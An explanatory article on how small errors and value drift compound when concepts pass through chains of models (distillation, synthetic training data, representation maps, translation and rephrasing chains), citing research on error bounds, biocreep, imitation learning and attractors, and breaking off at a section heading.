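# How small errors compound when concepts pass through chains of models

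## Chains of models and what counts as an error

AI developers now train many of their models partly on material that earlier models wrote. In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described how it does this. People at the company write a constitution, a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why, and use it to train Claude. Claude then uses the constitution to produce more training data, including conversations in which the document might matter, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. This data can be used to train future Claude models. A later model may therefore learn a distinction, such as the line between tact and flattery, from examples that an earlier model wrote after being trained on the constitution.

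Something can go slightly wrong at each of these steps. The document leaves things out, Claude learns it imperfectly, and the examples cover only some of the situations a later model will encounter. The size of the final error depends on whether these small errors add up, multiply, cancel or die out.

A *concept* is a distinction that a person or a model draws, and it shows in how they sort cases and act on them. Two models share a concept of flattery if they identify the same replies as flattery and treat those replies the same way, even if they would define the word differently. A *chain* is a series of steps in which each step receives a concept only in the form the previous step gave it. Each step, such as a translation, a map between models or a round of training, is a *link*. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, so a new Claude model can also learn directly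 from the document and, to that extent, bypass the chain.

*Link error* is the difference between what a link should have passed on and what it did. *Drift* is the total difference between a chain's current state and its starting point. Both depend on the choice of standard. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on Claude's behaviour, but a developer who measures drift from that document will miss whatever its authors meant and failed to put into words. Measuring that first link, from intention to text, requires asking the authors to judge actual cases. The standard can also change if Anthropic revises the document, and a model that still follows the old text is then in error even though the model hasn't changed.

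### Text, training data and vectors

A concept can pass between models in three media. In text, one model writes a message, and another reads it and acts on it without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Text is the easiest medium to inspect because people can read it too, but different readers may interpret the same words differently.

Training data consist of many examples, which change the new model's weights. No single example has to state the concept. The model infers a rule from the examples and has to extrapolate to cases they don't cover. The Claude chain starts with text and continues with training data.

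The third medium is the vector, a list of numbers that a model computes internally. Researchers can fit a map that converts one model's vectors into another's, which carries a concept across without words. People cannot check a vector by reading it, as they can a sentence.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed it as a way to transfer what a large model had learned to a small one. An ordinary label gives the student only the right answer, while a teacher's output gives a probability for every answer, and the ratios among the wrong answers are informative. In the paper's example, a good image model shown a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times larger than the one it gives to "carrot".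 A student that learns these ratios also learns which things the teacher treats as similar, and this is a good part of any concept.

*Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives the example of a teacher that assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to three classes. Class 2 is evidently more like class 1 than class 3 is, but the gap between 0.04 and 0.01 may be too small to affect training much. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the *temperature*, a number that divides the model's raw scores before a formula turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the same output becomes roughly 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. The student trains at the raised temperature and uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

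A common measure of the mismatch between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible answer, divide the teacher's probability *p* by the student's probability *q*, take the logarithm, and average the results with the teacher's probabilities as weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is the average extra surprise of someone who expects answers to follow the student's probabilities when they actually follow the teacher's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match exactly, and it becomes large when the student assigns almost no probability to an answer that is likely under the teacher. Hinton and colleagues minimise cross-entropy, which exceeds the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so the same student minimises both.

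Suppose one student of the teacher above gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. It is less confident in class 1 than the teacher but keeps the ratio between the two wrong classes, and its divergence is about 0.017. A second student gives 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. It matches the teacher's confidence in class 1, but its divergence is about 0.042 because it swaps the probabilities of the other two classes. Both students choose class 1, so a test that compares only top answers detects no link error in either.

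A language model produces such a set of probabilities at every step, one for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A developer with full access to the teacher can train a student to match these probabilities directly. Often the student gets only text that the teacher wrote, as with Claude's synthetic conversations, and learns the probabilities indirectly from how often tokens occur. A token that the teacher would choose once in a million times may never appear in that text. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) mentions several methods that align the student's intermediate representations with the teacher's, as well as its outputs.

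### Representation spaces

Those intermediate representations are vectors, or lists of numbers. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a new vector. A representation space is the space of vectors in which a model encodes its inputs at a given layer. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open language models from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, the vectors have 1,536 numbers in the smallest model and 6,144 in the largest.

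Suppose model A represents each request as two numbers, with dangerous requests near (4, 1) and safe ones near (1, 4), and treats a request as dangerous when the first number is larger. Model B draws the same distinction with the numbers in reverse order, so a map that swaps them preserves every classification. Now suppose the map is slightly wrong and also adds 0.3 to the first number after the swap. It turns a clearly dangerous request at (4, 1) into (1.3, 4), which model B still treats as dangerous. But it turns a borderline dangerous request at (3.1, 3.0) into (3.3, 3.1), which model B treats as safe. The same small error doesn't affect how model B classifies most requests, but it changes the result for a few near the boundary.

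A vector can also represent a tendency in behaviour. Adding a suitable *steering vector* to a model's internal state changes how the model behaves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher model's bias as such a vector.

### Random error and bias

The faulty map in the example can turn a dangerous request into a safe one but never the reverse. Statisticians call an error that consistently goes in one direction a *bias*, which here doesn't imply prejudice. *Random error* varies in direction. If a developer could run the same link many times, changing only what is left to chance, such as which examples the teacher happened to write, the average error would be the bias and the spread around that average would be the random error.

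A larger set of examples reduces random error, because the individual errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce bias. If a teacher gets the same kind of case wrong every time, a set ten times the size will contain ten times as many of those errors.

The K2 Team did not verify most of the synthetic training data for *K2-Horizon*. It did not compare mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code, although it did filter out truncated texts and endless loops. The team reasons that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that the few wrong tokens are ordinary noise. This is a fair argument for errors that vary from one solution to the next, but a much weaker one for a mistake that the generating model keeps repeating.

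### Drift from the predecessor and drift from the origin

A developer who wants to know how far a model has moved has to decide what to compare it with. The nearest candidate is the previous version. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple statistic for this, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr\,[\,g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

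Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering or declining. The formula measures drift from the predecessor. Replacing version *t* with version 0 gives drift from the origin. The two measures can differ greatly for the same chain.

Suppose 1,000 test requests are ranked by danger. The original model refuses the 300 most dangerous and answers the rest. The developer accepts a new version if it differs from its predecessor on no more than 3% of the requests. Each of the next ten versions in the chain answers the 20 least dangerous requests that its predecessor refused.

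| Version | Requests refused | Difference from predecessor | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | – | – |
| 1 | 280 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 200 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 2% | 20% |

Every version passes the check, and the tenth answers two thirds of the requests that the original refused.

If a coin flip decides at each link whether the line moves up or down, the tenth version ends within 40 places of the original in about two thirds of chains, and 200 places away in only one chain in 512. Comparing each version with its predecessor still gives 2% at every link. This check therefore cannot distinguish steady bias from random error that largely cancels, but a comparison with the original version can.

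Medical statisticians call the same problem biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the current standard by more than a set margin. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes a hypothetical sequence of four treatments, each tested only against the one before it, that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. To counter biocreep in migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the older trials that compared the reference drug with a placebo.

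*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) develops a similar rule for AI agents that modify themselves. An update has to improve on the current version in some respect, but on the abilities the developer wants to protect, it is compared with a fixed reference version and may fall short only by a set tolerance. When the developer replaces the reference, the new one has to pass its own test against the old. The largest permitted loss since the first reference is therefore the sum of all the tolerances. With five replacements at 2 points each and a current tolerance of 3 points, the total is 13 points, which the developer can calculate in advance. The sum is valid only while the tests and the mix of cases stay the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also recommends testing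 the initial, intermediate and final versions of a system on common reference tasks.

A reference is hard to keep fixed when another language model does the grading, because an unannounced update to the grader can look exactly like a change in the system under test. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes checking the grader on a set of items whose human labels never change, so that any shift in its scores on those items shows that the grader has changed.

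Comparison with the origin counts improvements as well as losses, so a high figure is a reason to look at the requests in question but doesn't by itself show that the answers got worse. *RADE* also points out that its statistic misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. An old test set may contain nothing like the requests people send today, so the framework pairs it with a fresh one.

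### How much of the chain people can inspect

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and it depends on people being able to find out what a model has learned. That becomes harder as models generate more of the training data. Four of the six *K2-Horizon* models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the project's training data are synthetic, which its developers describe as the biggest change from their previous model. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 250,000 years to read the synthetic data.

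Other developers work on a similar scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens. Most of the synthetic tokens came from rephrasing, which keeps the chain back to a source document short. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic training corpus generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Anthropic researchers use an internal model to generate training data, although Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also lists human annotation among the company's sources.

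This means that more of what a model learns has passed through at least one earlier model, though it doesn't prove that anything is drifting. The number of passes may grow with each *generation*, a round of training in which the previous model supplies data for the next. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) surveys the extensive research on one possible outcome, model collapse, which is a loss of quality or variety over generations. A shift in values could be harder to notice, because the model might remain just as capable. Some alignment proposals, such as iterated distillation and amplification, rely on a long chain by design.

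People can still read samples, which the K2 Team considers one of its most valuable practices. A random sample of 1,000 documents will almost certainly include a defect that occurs in one document in 100, but it will miss a defect that occurs in one in 10,000 about nine times out of ten. A slight bias, such as a few more permissive answers than a constitution's writers would have given, may not be visible in any single document. To find it, people have to count such answers across many documents and compare the result with a standard from outside the chain.

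## How small errors add up, multiply or die out

Suppose a model scores replies from 0 to 1 for how flattering they are, and a chain of later models learns to do the same, each from the one before. Each later model makes its own error and inherits the errors of earlier ones. How the inherited error changes depends on the *error growth factor* L, the number by which a model multiplies a difference already present in its input.

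### The basic bound

Write $d_k$ for the drift after *k* links. Even with a correct input, link *k* would get the score wrong by up to $e_k$, its link error. But its input is already off by $d_{k-1}$, and the link turns this into a difference of up to $L\,d_{k-1}$ in its output. Therefore

$$d_k \le L\,d_{k-1} + e_k$$

The chain starts with no drift. After one link the drift is at most $e_1$, after two it is at most $L e_1 + e_2$, and after three at most $L^2 e_1 + L e_2 + e_3$. After N links,

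$$d_N \le \sum_{k=1}^{N} L^{N-k} e_k$$

Each error enters the sum once, and every later link multiplies it by $L$. If the links have different growth factors, $L^{N-k}$ becomes the product of the factors of all links after link *k*.

The table gives the bound when every link has an error of 0.02.

| Growth factor L | After 5 links | After 10 links | After 20 links | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
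| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.149 | 0.519 | 3.73 | none |

At L = 0.8, old errors shrink by a fifth at each link, and the drift cannot exceed 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.10, however long the chain is. At L = 1, the errors add up. At L = 1.2, they multiply, and after 20 links the bound is 3.73. Two scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so by then the bound no longer rules anything out.

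The growth factor also determines which links matter most. In the ten-link chain with L = 1.2, the first three links account for half the bound. With L = 0.8, the last three account for more than half. A developer who can check only a few links closely should choose early ones if errors grow and late ones if they shrink.

A growth factor below 1 isn't good in itself. A link that scores every reply 0.5 has a factor of 0, because its output no longer depends on its input, but it has destroyed the concept. This loss appears in the formula as a link error of up to 0.5. A useful link pulls scores back towards the right values, as training partly on fresh data can do. An orthogonal map preserves all distances, so it has L = 1.

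### Bias and random error

The bound counts only the sizes of errors, as if they all went in the same direction, which is correct for a bias. With L = 1, bias grows in proportion to the number of links, N, so a bias of 0.02 per link adds up to 0.50 over 25 links. Independent random errors partly cancel. Their variances add up, so their typical total grows in proportion to √N, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 produce a typical drift of 0.02 × √25 = 0.10 over the same 25 links.

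Even a weak bias therefore outgrows the random error in a long enough chain. If each link has a random error of 0.02 and a bias of only 0.005, the two contribute equally after 16 links. After 64 links, the bias contributes 0.32 and the random error 0.16. Yet at a single link the bias is only a quarter the size of the random error, so a developer would have to average dozens of runs of that link to see it clearly.

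Cancellation helps less when L is above 1. Ten random errors of 0.02 in a chain with L = 1.2 produce a typical drift of 0.18, well below the worst case of 0.52, but the drift still grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The square root also requires errors to be independent, which they tend not to be in chains, since an early error changes what later links receive. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove a version that allows for some dependence. They study a language model that queries outside tools many times and can base each query on earlier answers. They score each answer's distortion from 0 to 1, combining missing or wrong facts with differences in meaning, and add up the scores over T queries. They assume that an answer's influence on later ones shrinks by a constant factor β at each step.

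Their proof follows the best available forecast of the final total, updated after each answer. Because influence fades, one answer can move the forecast by no more than a fixed amount *c*. A forecast that moves in limited steps, with no predictable direction, is unlikely to end far from where it began. The chance that the total exceeds its expected value by more than

$$c\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)},\qquad c = 1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

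is at most η. Here α, which is at most 1, sets the strength of an answer's influence, and the formula for *c* applies to a simple chain without branches.

The authors conclude that exponential failure is impossible under these assumptions. This is true of the total by construction, since each query can add at most 1. The guarantee about deviations can also be very loose. With α = 1, β = 0.7 and η = 0.05, it allows an excess of about 33 for ten queries, although the total cannot be more than 10. At these values, the guarantee is uninformative until the chain is longer than about 110 queries.

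In tests, the team used a tighter band based on the dependence it measured. Over 50 chains of ten queries, Qwen2-7B's total distortion averaged 5.26, within the band's upper limit of 9.15. More informatively, distortion stayed at about 0.50 to 0.55 per query in chains of up to 60 queries, so late answers were hardly worse than early ones. The set-up made this outcome more likely, because the tools returned fixed, stored answers and the experimenters controlled how often a query built on previous ones. The team recommends returning to an authoritative source about every nine queries when β is 0.7, because less than 5% of an answer's influence remains by then.

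### When one failure ruins the result

Some results are simply right or wrong, and one bad step can spoil them. If each of N links fails with probability *e*, the chance that the chain fails is

$$1-(1-e)^N$$

At a 2% failure rate per link, this gives an overall failure rate of 18% for ten links, slightly less than the 20% from adding up the rates. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis on the limits of AI systems, Guo (2026) calculates that a 5% failure rate per step gives 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. At that rate, a chain can have at most two steps if overall failure is to stay below 10%, unless something such as majority voting lowers the rate at each step.

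The formula assumes that links fail independently and that no later link repairs a failure. When ten links each fail on 5% of cases, the formula gives the 40% failure rate above. But the chain fails on only 5% of cases if all ten links fail on the same difficult ones, and on 50% if no two links fail on the same case.

In the formula, *e* should measure how often a link fails when every link before it was right. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model reports a company's costs as 71.2 billion dollars instead of 63.1 billion, and the next model calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure. The second error makes the report worse, but it doesn't make the chain more likely to fail, because the chain had already failed. A developer who counts both errors when estimating *e* will get too high a failure rate from the formula.

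*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of agents under attack. It calls the formula only a coarse upper bound, because later agents can partly compensate for earlier errors.

Errors sometimes correct each other by chance. If a chain passes on yes-or-no labels and each link has a 2% chance of flipping each label, 87% of the labels will have flipped at least once after 100 links. Many will have flipped back, so only 49% will be wrong, but that is still about as inaccurate as choosing labels by coin flip.

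### What later links can and cannot recover

Information theory measures that loss with *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half the original labels are yes, each label carries one bit. The chain's label holds 0.86 bits of information about the original after one link, 0.35 after ten and almost none after 100.

Under the *data processing inequality*, no link can hold more information about the original than the link before it, provided each link receives only the previous link's output and has no outside source. This is true even if the model at the end of the chain is more capable than the others.

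*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the inequality to a single model answering a prompt. Whatever the model's size, its answer cannot contain more information about the correct response than the prompt does. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty that the prompt can resolve. Retrieved documents, examples and tools raise the ceiling by supplying information that the prompt lacks. Anthropic's constitution raises it in the same way for a new Claude model that trains on it directly.

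The inequality limits information, not accuracy. A link that reverses every label makes the largest possible error but loses no information, and a later link that reverses them again restores the concept. Smaller distortions can also be reversible. A reader who knows English can fill in the missing letter in "decline requests for expl_sives". The repaired text is closer to the original than the damaged text was, but it contains no more information about the original.

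A later model may also have learned more about the subject than the message conveys. A model trained on human writing has already learned something about what people mean by flattery, and it can use that to correct a poor set of examples. This information reached the model from people by a second route, so the condition of the inequality no longer holds.

When later models use background knowledge to repair errors, they reduce drift in common concepts but can increase it in unusual ones. For example, if the original concept counted sincere but excessive praise as flattery, a later model may mistake those cases for noise and remove them.

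A checker that corrects errors is another outside source. Majumdar shows that perfect corrections along the way can slow the build-up of errors in a long output, and argues that this works better for code than for poetry. A checker can catch a mistake in code close to where it occurs, because whether a line is valid depends mostly on nearby lines, but whether a word suits a poem may depend on lines that the model hasn't written yet. By this reasoning, rules with clear local tests should be easier to protect in a chain than concepts that depend on the whole situation.

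### Mistakes that change later inputs

The calculations so far treat each link error as fixed. But developers usually measure link error on inputs like those in the training data, and a chain's own mistakes can lead it to inputs unlike those. Researchers in *imitation learning*, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, have long studied this problem.

A program that learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver gets few examples of a car near the edge of the road. If a small mistake takes the car there, the program has little to imitate and may make a larger mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the gap between the program's performance and the driver's can grow with the square of the number of steps.

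Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each of T steps, as long as it stays in situations that the expert would encounter. After its first mistake, every remaining step may go wrong. A first mistake at step 1 can spoil T steps, one at step 2 can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about half of εT². The number is higher if the mistakes fall mostly on early steps, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound as εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10 spoiled steps, compared with an expected 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

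Quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. If the program has a 2% error rate on correct inputs, Kääriäinen's formula gives 0.98 expected mistakes over ten steps when it works from its own predictions, compared with 0.2 if it were always given the correct previous item.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts for itself, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action. These labels are added to all the earlier data, the learner trains again on the whole set, and the process repeats. The learner is therefore taught what to do in the situations that its own mistakes create.

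The analysis compares the learner with a series of hybrids. In one, the expert takes over for the last step, in the next for the last two steps, and so on until the expert does everything. The differences between neighbouring hybrids add up to the learner's total extra cost. Each difference is at most the chance of a wrong action at that step times *u*, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. The total is at most

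$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. With *u* = 3 and the numbers above, it is 0.3.

The improvement depends on several conditions. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* may be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. The learner must also be able to imitate the expert in the new situations, where the right action may be harder to predict. Finally, DAgger's guarantee requires the expert to keep answering for a number of rounds that grows roughly with *u* times T. Despite this requirement, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard method.

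Errors can grow faster than quadratically when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the system being controlled is stable, because the imperfect learner and the system feed back on each other. It also finds that expert data with good coverage of possible states avoids the problem. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding appears milder when states and actions are discrete. Text is discrete and internal representations are continuous, but it is uncertain how far results about control apply to either.

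Tests of link error in a chain of models should use the cases that each model will actually pass on, with labels from people or another source outside the chain. A model that classifies its predecessor's training examples almost perfectly may do much worse on those cases.

### Growth factors in chains of model steps

In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) work out L for chains in which a language model takes its own output as input. They model step-by-step reasoning as a series of questions, each of which can depend on earlier questions and answers. In their example, a model calculates 7 × 26 in four steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182. If it answers 15 to the first question, the second becomes 10 × 15, and the final result is 192. If it instead answers 43 to 7 × 6, the final result is 183. An error of one can grow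 to ten or stay at one, depending on the steps that follow it.

The theory uses two numbers. When two questions differ slightly, the model's answers can differ by up to φ times as much. When earlier questions and answers differ, the next question can differ by up to δ times as much. In the simplest case the growth factor is their product, and the *amplification factor* for K questions is

$$\alpha_K = 1+\varphi\delta+(\varphi\delta)^2+\dots+(\varphi\delta)^{K-2}$$

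This is the sum from the basic bound, with L = φδ. The sum stays bounded when L is below 1, grows linearly when L equals 1, and grows exponentially when L is above 1.

The product φδ can be misleading when φ is below 1 and δ is above 1. With φ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, the product is 0.75 and the simple sum for ten questions is about 3.7, but the exact factor is about 30. An error in one question can pass straight into the next without going through the model's answer, so δ multiplies it each time and φ never reduces it. A chain of stable models may therefore still be unstable because of how it builds one input from another.

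Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed number of steps, a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, and a known rule for generating questions. They also require φ and δ to be finite and a similar limit on how much the loss changes in response to small differences. They prove that if any of these limits is missing, the final loss can be as large as the scale allows, even when the model's answers are arbitrarily close to the truth on every question. A concept that sorts cases into two classes breaks such a limit because its output jumps at the boundary, so the bound can apply to the score behind a classification but not to the classification itself.

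Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, estimate growth factors in actual language models. At each reasoning step, they measure how strongly a small change in an earlier step could affect the current one. They multiply these numbers along each path an error could take, then add the products. For small transformers trained on simple mathematical functions, they prove that training leads to numbers below 1. Errors then fade, and longer reasoning gives better answers.

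The results for language models were less favourable. The team fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of one to two billion parameters to carry out algorithms on small graphs, such as shortest-path search. As the number of steps increased from one to six, both the bound and the actual loss from accumulated errors rose steeply. But the bound was about eight times the actual loss for Qwen, and between 100,000 and a million times for Llama and Gemma.

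One reason for such gaps is that the bound multiplies the maximum growth factors of the links. Suppose one link doubles horizontal differences between vectors and halves vertical ones, and the next link does the opposite. Each has L = 2, so the bound allows a difference to grow fourfold, but the pair leaves every difference unchanged. After five such pairs, the bound allows growth by a factor of 1,024, while the true factor is still 1. A real error would reach the bound only if it lay in the most sensitive direction at every link. Errors also partly cancel, later links correct some of them, and many quantities have a fixed maximum.

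An estimated bound can also be too low. Li and colleagues use the largest sensitivity found in their dataset in place of the maximum over all possible inputs, so the sensitivity at an unusual input could exceed their estimate.

Such bounds are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting drift. Li and colleagues found that training on fewer intermediate steps reduced the amplification factor 92-fold on one task and 181-fold on another, but increased the error at each step. A moderate number of steps worked best. For three training methods tested on Llama and Gemma, the bound gave the same ranking as the measured loss, though its values were far too high.

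## Text passed from one model to the next

In a *transmission chain*, a model receives a text with an instruction, such as to translate or rephrase it, and passes only its output to the next model. Psychologists have run such chains with people since the 1930s, and children play them as the telephone game. No model is retrained along the way, and researchers can measure drift directly because they still have the original text.

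### A hundred round trips through another language

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English documents into a bridge language and back 100 times. They used 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news articles from 2024). A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split the returned English text into single facts and checked them against the original. The factual score is the share of these facts that the original supports. It falls when a model invents or changes something, but a text that only leaves facts out can still get a perfect score.

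The table gives the average change in this score per round trip for the news articles.

| Model | French | German | Vietnamese | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.007 | −0.011 | −0.027 | −0.024 | −0.038 |
| Both, chosen at random | −0.007 | – | – | – | −0.035 |

These averages cannot describe a steady rate over 100 rounds, because the score starts at 1 and a constant loss of 0.038 per round would reduce it to zero within 27 rounds. They are better for comparing chains than for predicting a chain's final score.

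Both models lost facts four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues had expected languages that resemble English to do better, and they note that the languages with non-Latin scripts did badly. Script cannot be the whole explanation, because Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet and still did worse than Chinese with Mistral. They also suggest that the models had seen less text in some languages during training, which fits this result better.

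The meaning of one article changed as Llama repeatedly translated it into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver is fined after slabs fall off the vehicle and wreck a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus is fined $50,000 because a large rock came loose from it. By the fiftieth, the bus receives $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it, and by the hundredth, the compensation goes to a small car. The number stayed the same through all 100 rounds, but the party at fault became the victim. No later model could have detected the error, because nothing in the text it received pointed to the lorry driver.

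In the mixed chains, one of the two models was chosen at random for each translation. When the text was translated through Thai, the mixed chain's result fell between those of the two models alone. For French, Mohamed and colleagues describe the mixed chain as slightly worse than either model alone, but its factual loss equals Mistral's to three decimal places. This is weak evidence that mixing models is harmful in itself.

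Chains with several bridge languages lost almost all of the facts. When Llama and Mistral translated text through both French and Thai in each round, only 6% of the facts were still correct after ten rounds. Adding Chinese and German lowered this to 5%, but the faster loss may only be due to each round taking five translations instead of three. Adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, to the French and Thai chain raised the figure to 7.5%. All three chains ended at about 4%. When the models rephrased English text instead of translating it, however, the chain with all three models declined fastest.

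### Temperature and stricter instructions

Temperature also affects which words a model chooses when it writes. Raising it evens out the model's probabilities. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always takes the most probable token, a method known as *greedy decoding*.

Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate 30 news articles into French and back at five temperatures. At temperatures near zero, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and did not level off. One article reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish associations after spectators booed the national anthems. After 100 rounds near zero, these details were still intact. At 0.75, the article described the anthems themselves as offensive, and at 1, only a reference to "incidents" before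 the match remained.

The levelling off occurs because, with greedy decoding, a model gives the same rewrite every time it receives the same sentence, so once a sentence recurs, the chain repeats itself from then on. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports such loops when models rephrased single sentences. Qwen2.5-7B switched between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" at every round. Llama soon alternated between "The story commences" and "The narrative begins" and never returned to the original "we".

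At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 rounds and 104 to 163 in 500, depending on the type of text. In roughly two thirds or more of the chains, new sentences were still appearing in the last 50 rounds. Each new sentence is another chance for the meaning to change, although new wording can also preserve it.

Low temperature therefore removes most of the random error but leaves bias in place. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measures one such bias, the tendency of language models to change how certain a text sounds. Greedy decoding made this distortion 9% to 20% worse. When models repeatedly paraphrased their own output, most of the distortion in one dataset came from the first rewrite. A low-temperature chain may therefore be stable from the second link on, but only after the first link has restated a possibility as a fact.

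In the translation chains, too, more facts stayed correct as the prompt became stricter, though some loss remained. The simplest prompt that Mohamed and colleagues tested only named the two languages, while the strictest told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. This test again used Llama and 30 articles.

### Attractors

An *attractor* is a state that a chain moves towards from many different starting points. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for attractors in chains of 50 links, using six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B. They started from 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, and ran five chains from each. Depending on the chain, the models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. The team scored every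 text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from its value in the original:

$$x_{50}=a+s\,x_0$$

The slope *s* is the growth factor of the whole chain. If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings the property ever closer to the attractor's position, $a/(1-s)$. The attractor's strength is $1-|s|$. At a strength of 1, the final value doesn't depend on the original text.

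Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, and after a chain of 50 links, texts that start at −0.8 end at 0.34 and texts that start at 0.8 end at 0.66. The slope is then 0.2, the strength 0.8 and the position 0.625. If every link contributed equally, each would have a growth factor of about 0.97, meaning it reduces differences by about 3%. Such a link would look almost faultless in a test of a single rewrite, but all 50 together remove four fifths of the original difference.

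Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, and tasks that gave the model more freedom had stronger ones. Compared with rephrasing a text, taking inspiration from it raised the strength by 0.04 to 0.24, and continuing it raised the strength by 0.22 to 0.42 (95% credible intervals). To test whether freedom was responsible, the team asked Llama 3 8B to rewrite texts with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom led to stronger attractors for every property except length. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, at toxicity levels close to zero.

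One of the original texts was a furious message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 links, GPT-3.5's "continue" chain had turned it into a tribute to a dead friend, and its "inspiration" chain had turned it into advice on building authentic relationships. The rephrasing chain's version was still about the quarrel, but the insults were gone. In that version the writer ended a friendship with the recipient, although the original began with the writer denying that they were friends.

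The two looser tasks ask for a new text, so moving away from the original isn't an error there. Only the rephrasing chains test how well models preserve a message. But the looser tasks are a fair model of agents replying to each other freely, and they show that such exchanges can reach similar results from different starting texts.

Higher temperatures strengthened the attractors in the two more constrained tasks, but not in the task where models continued a text. In chains that alternated between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models, so knowing how each model behaves alone is not enough to predict how a mixed chain will behave.

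### Why a chain can end at its models' own expectations

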